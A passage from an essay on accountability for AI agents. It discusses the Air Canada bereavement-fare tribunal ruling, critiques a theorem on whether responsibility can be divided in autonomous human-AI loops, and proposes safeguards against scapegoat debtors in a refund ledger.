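Courts can also hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't supply them, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that defence. The airline also denied Moffatt's estimate of the bereavement fare without giving its own figure, so the tribunal assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's number. A shop that deletes its ledger before a dispute could end up worse off than one that keeps an embarrassing entry. Such rulings help a customer less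 if they don't know a record exists or can't afford to bring a claim.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more fundamental objection is that some failures may have no fair division of responsibility, however good the records are. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem to this effect. They consider groups of people and AI agents, and give each party a share of the responsibility for an outcome. They argue that a legitimate scheme must satisfy four axioms:

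- *Attributability*: a party has a share only if its actions affected the chance of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability*: a party's share can't exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party has more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The smallest of these products is Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on how the parties in the loop respond to each other, and that no party can predict these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.

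By the foreseeability axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ, so all the shares together can't exceed n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In one of the paper's examples, a group of traders and trading agents has Λ = 0.621, just below the threshold. Each party can bear at most 0.379 of the responsibility, for a total of 1.137, which is enough to cover all of it. If the agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.70, the three parties can bear at most 0.90 in total, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

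Besides the loop, the proof assumes that each AI agent behaves, at least approximately, like a mixture of a policy that follows human wishes and a policy of its own. The loop must settle into a single stable pattern, and the connections between the parties must stay fixed during the analysis. A party must also have some ability to predict an outcome if and only if its actions affect that outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

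Two parts of the argument look weak. The limit of 1 − Λ treats a party with little information about an outcome as unable to predict it, but if the outcome happens 95% of the time, a party with no special information can still predict it with 95% confidence. The foreseeability axiom can also leave responsibility unassigned, even when there is no AI and no loop. If a lone driver's speeding has a 1% chance of causing a crash and the crash happens, the driver's share can be at most 1%, and nobody else can take the other 99%. For groups below the threshold, the proof avoids this problem by requiring the contributors' foresight to add up to at least 1, which isn't generally true.

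The theorem doesn't apply to the question of who owes the result under a commitment, because the answer doesn't rely on the foreseeability axiom. The shop owes the 20 euros because it promised them, whether or not it could have predicted the payments agent's mistake. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a scheme can still assign all the responsibility in a highly autonomous group if it gives up attributability and foreseeability. Courts do something similar with joint and several liability, which can make each of several defendants liable for the whole harm.

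If the theorem holds for a group of agents, recording their commitments in a ledger won't make it possible to divide blame fairly, because better records don't make the agents less autonomous. The theorem probably doesn't apply to the parcel refund, since the work passes in one direction, from the shop to the bank. A loop could form if a manager kept adjusting the refund cap in response to the agents' payments, and the agents changed their behaviour in response to the cap.

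### The debtor as scapegoat

If a debtor can owe something it neither caused nor foresaw, a powerful party has a reason to name someone else as the debtor. A shop might name a subsidiary with no money, or a junior employee who approves hundreds of refunds an hour. The ledger would then assign responsibility clearly but unfairly.

Acceptance is the first safeguard. In Baldoni and colleagues' scheme, as Cranefield and Oren describe it, an agent can be accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it must know what powers a role carries before taking it on. For a refund ledger, this means the shop can't make an employee a debtor just by entering a name. The employee must have agreed to owe the result and must have the power to bring it about, and approving a payment as part of a job meets neither condition.

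The customer needs a different safeguard, because a subsidiary may willingly accept a debt it can't pay. The ledger could require the debtor to be the company the customer believed she was dealing with, unless she agrees to another. The UNCITRAL rule would usually identify the same company, since it attributes the promise to whoever uses the agent. But it lets the parties agree on a different procedure, within the limits of mandatory law, so a shop could try to shift the responsibility through its terms of sale.

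The ledger should also keep the debtor separate from the cause of the breach. If an employee approved a payment of 100 euros when 120 had been promised, the entry can still name the shop as debtor, and the log can record what the employee saw on the screen. If the screen showed "refund of 100 euros" but not the promise of 120, the employee had no way to notice the shortfall.
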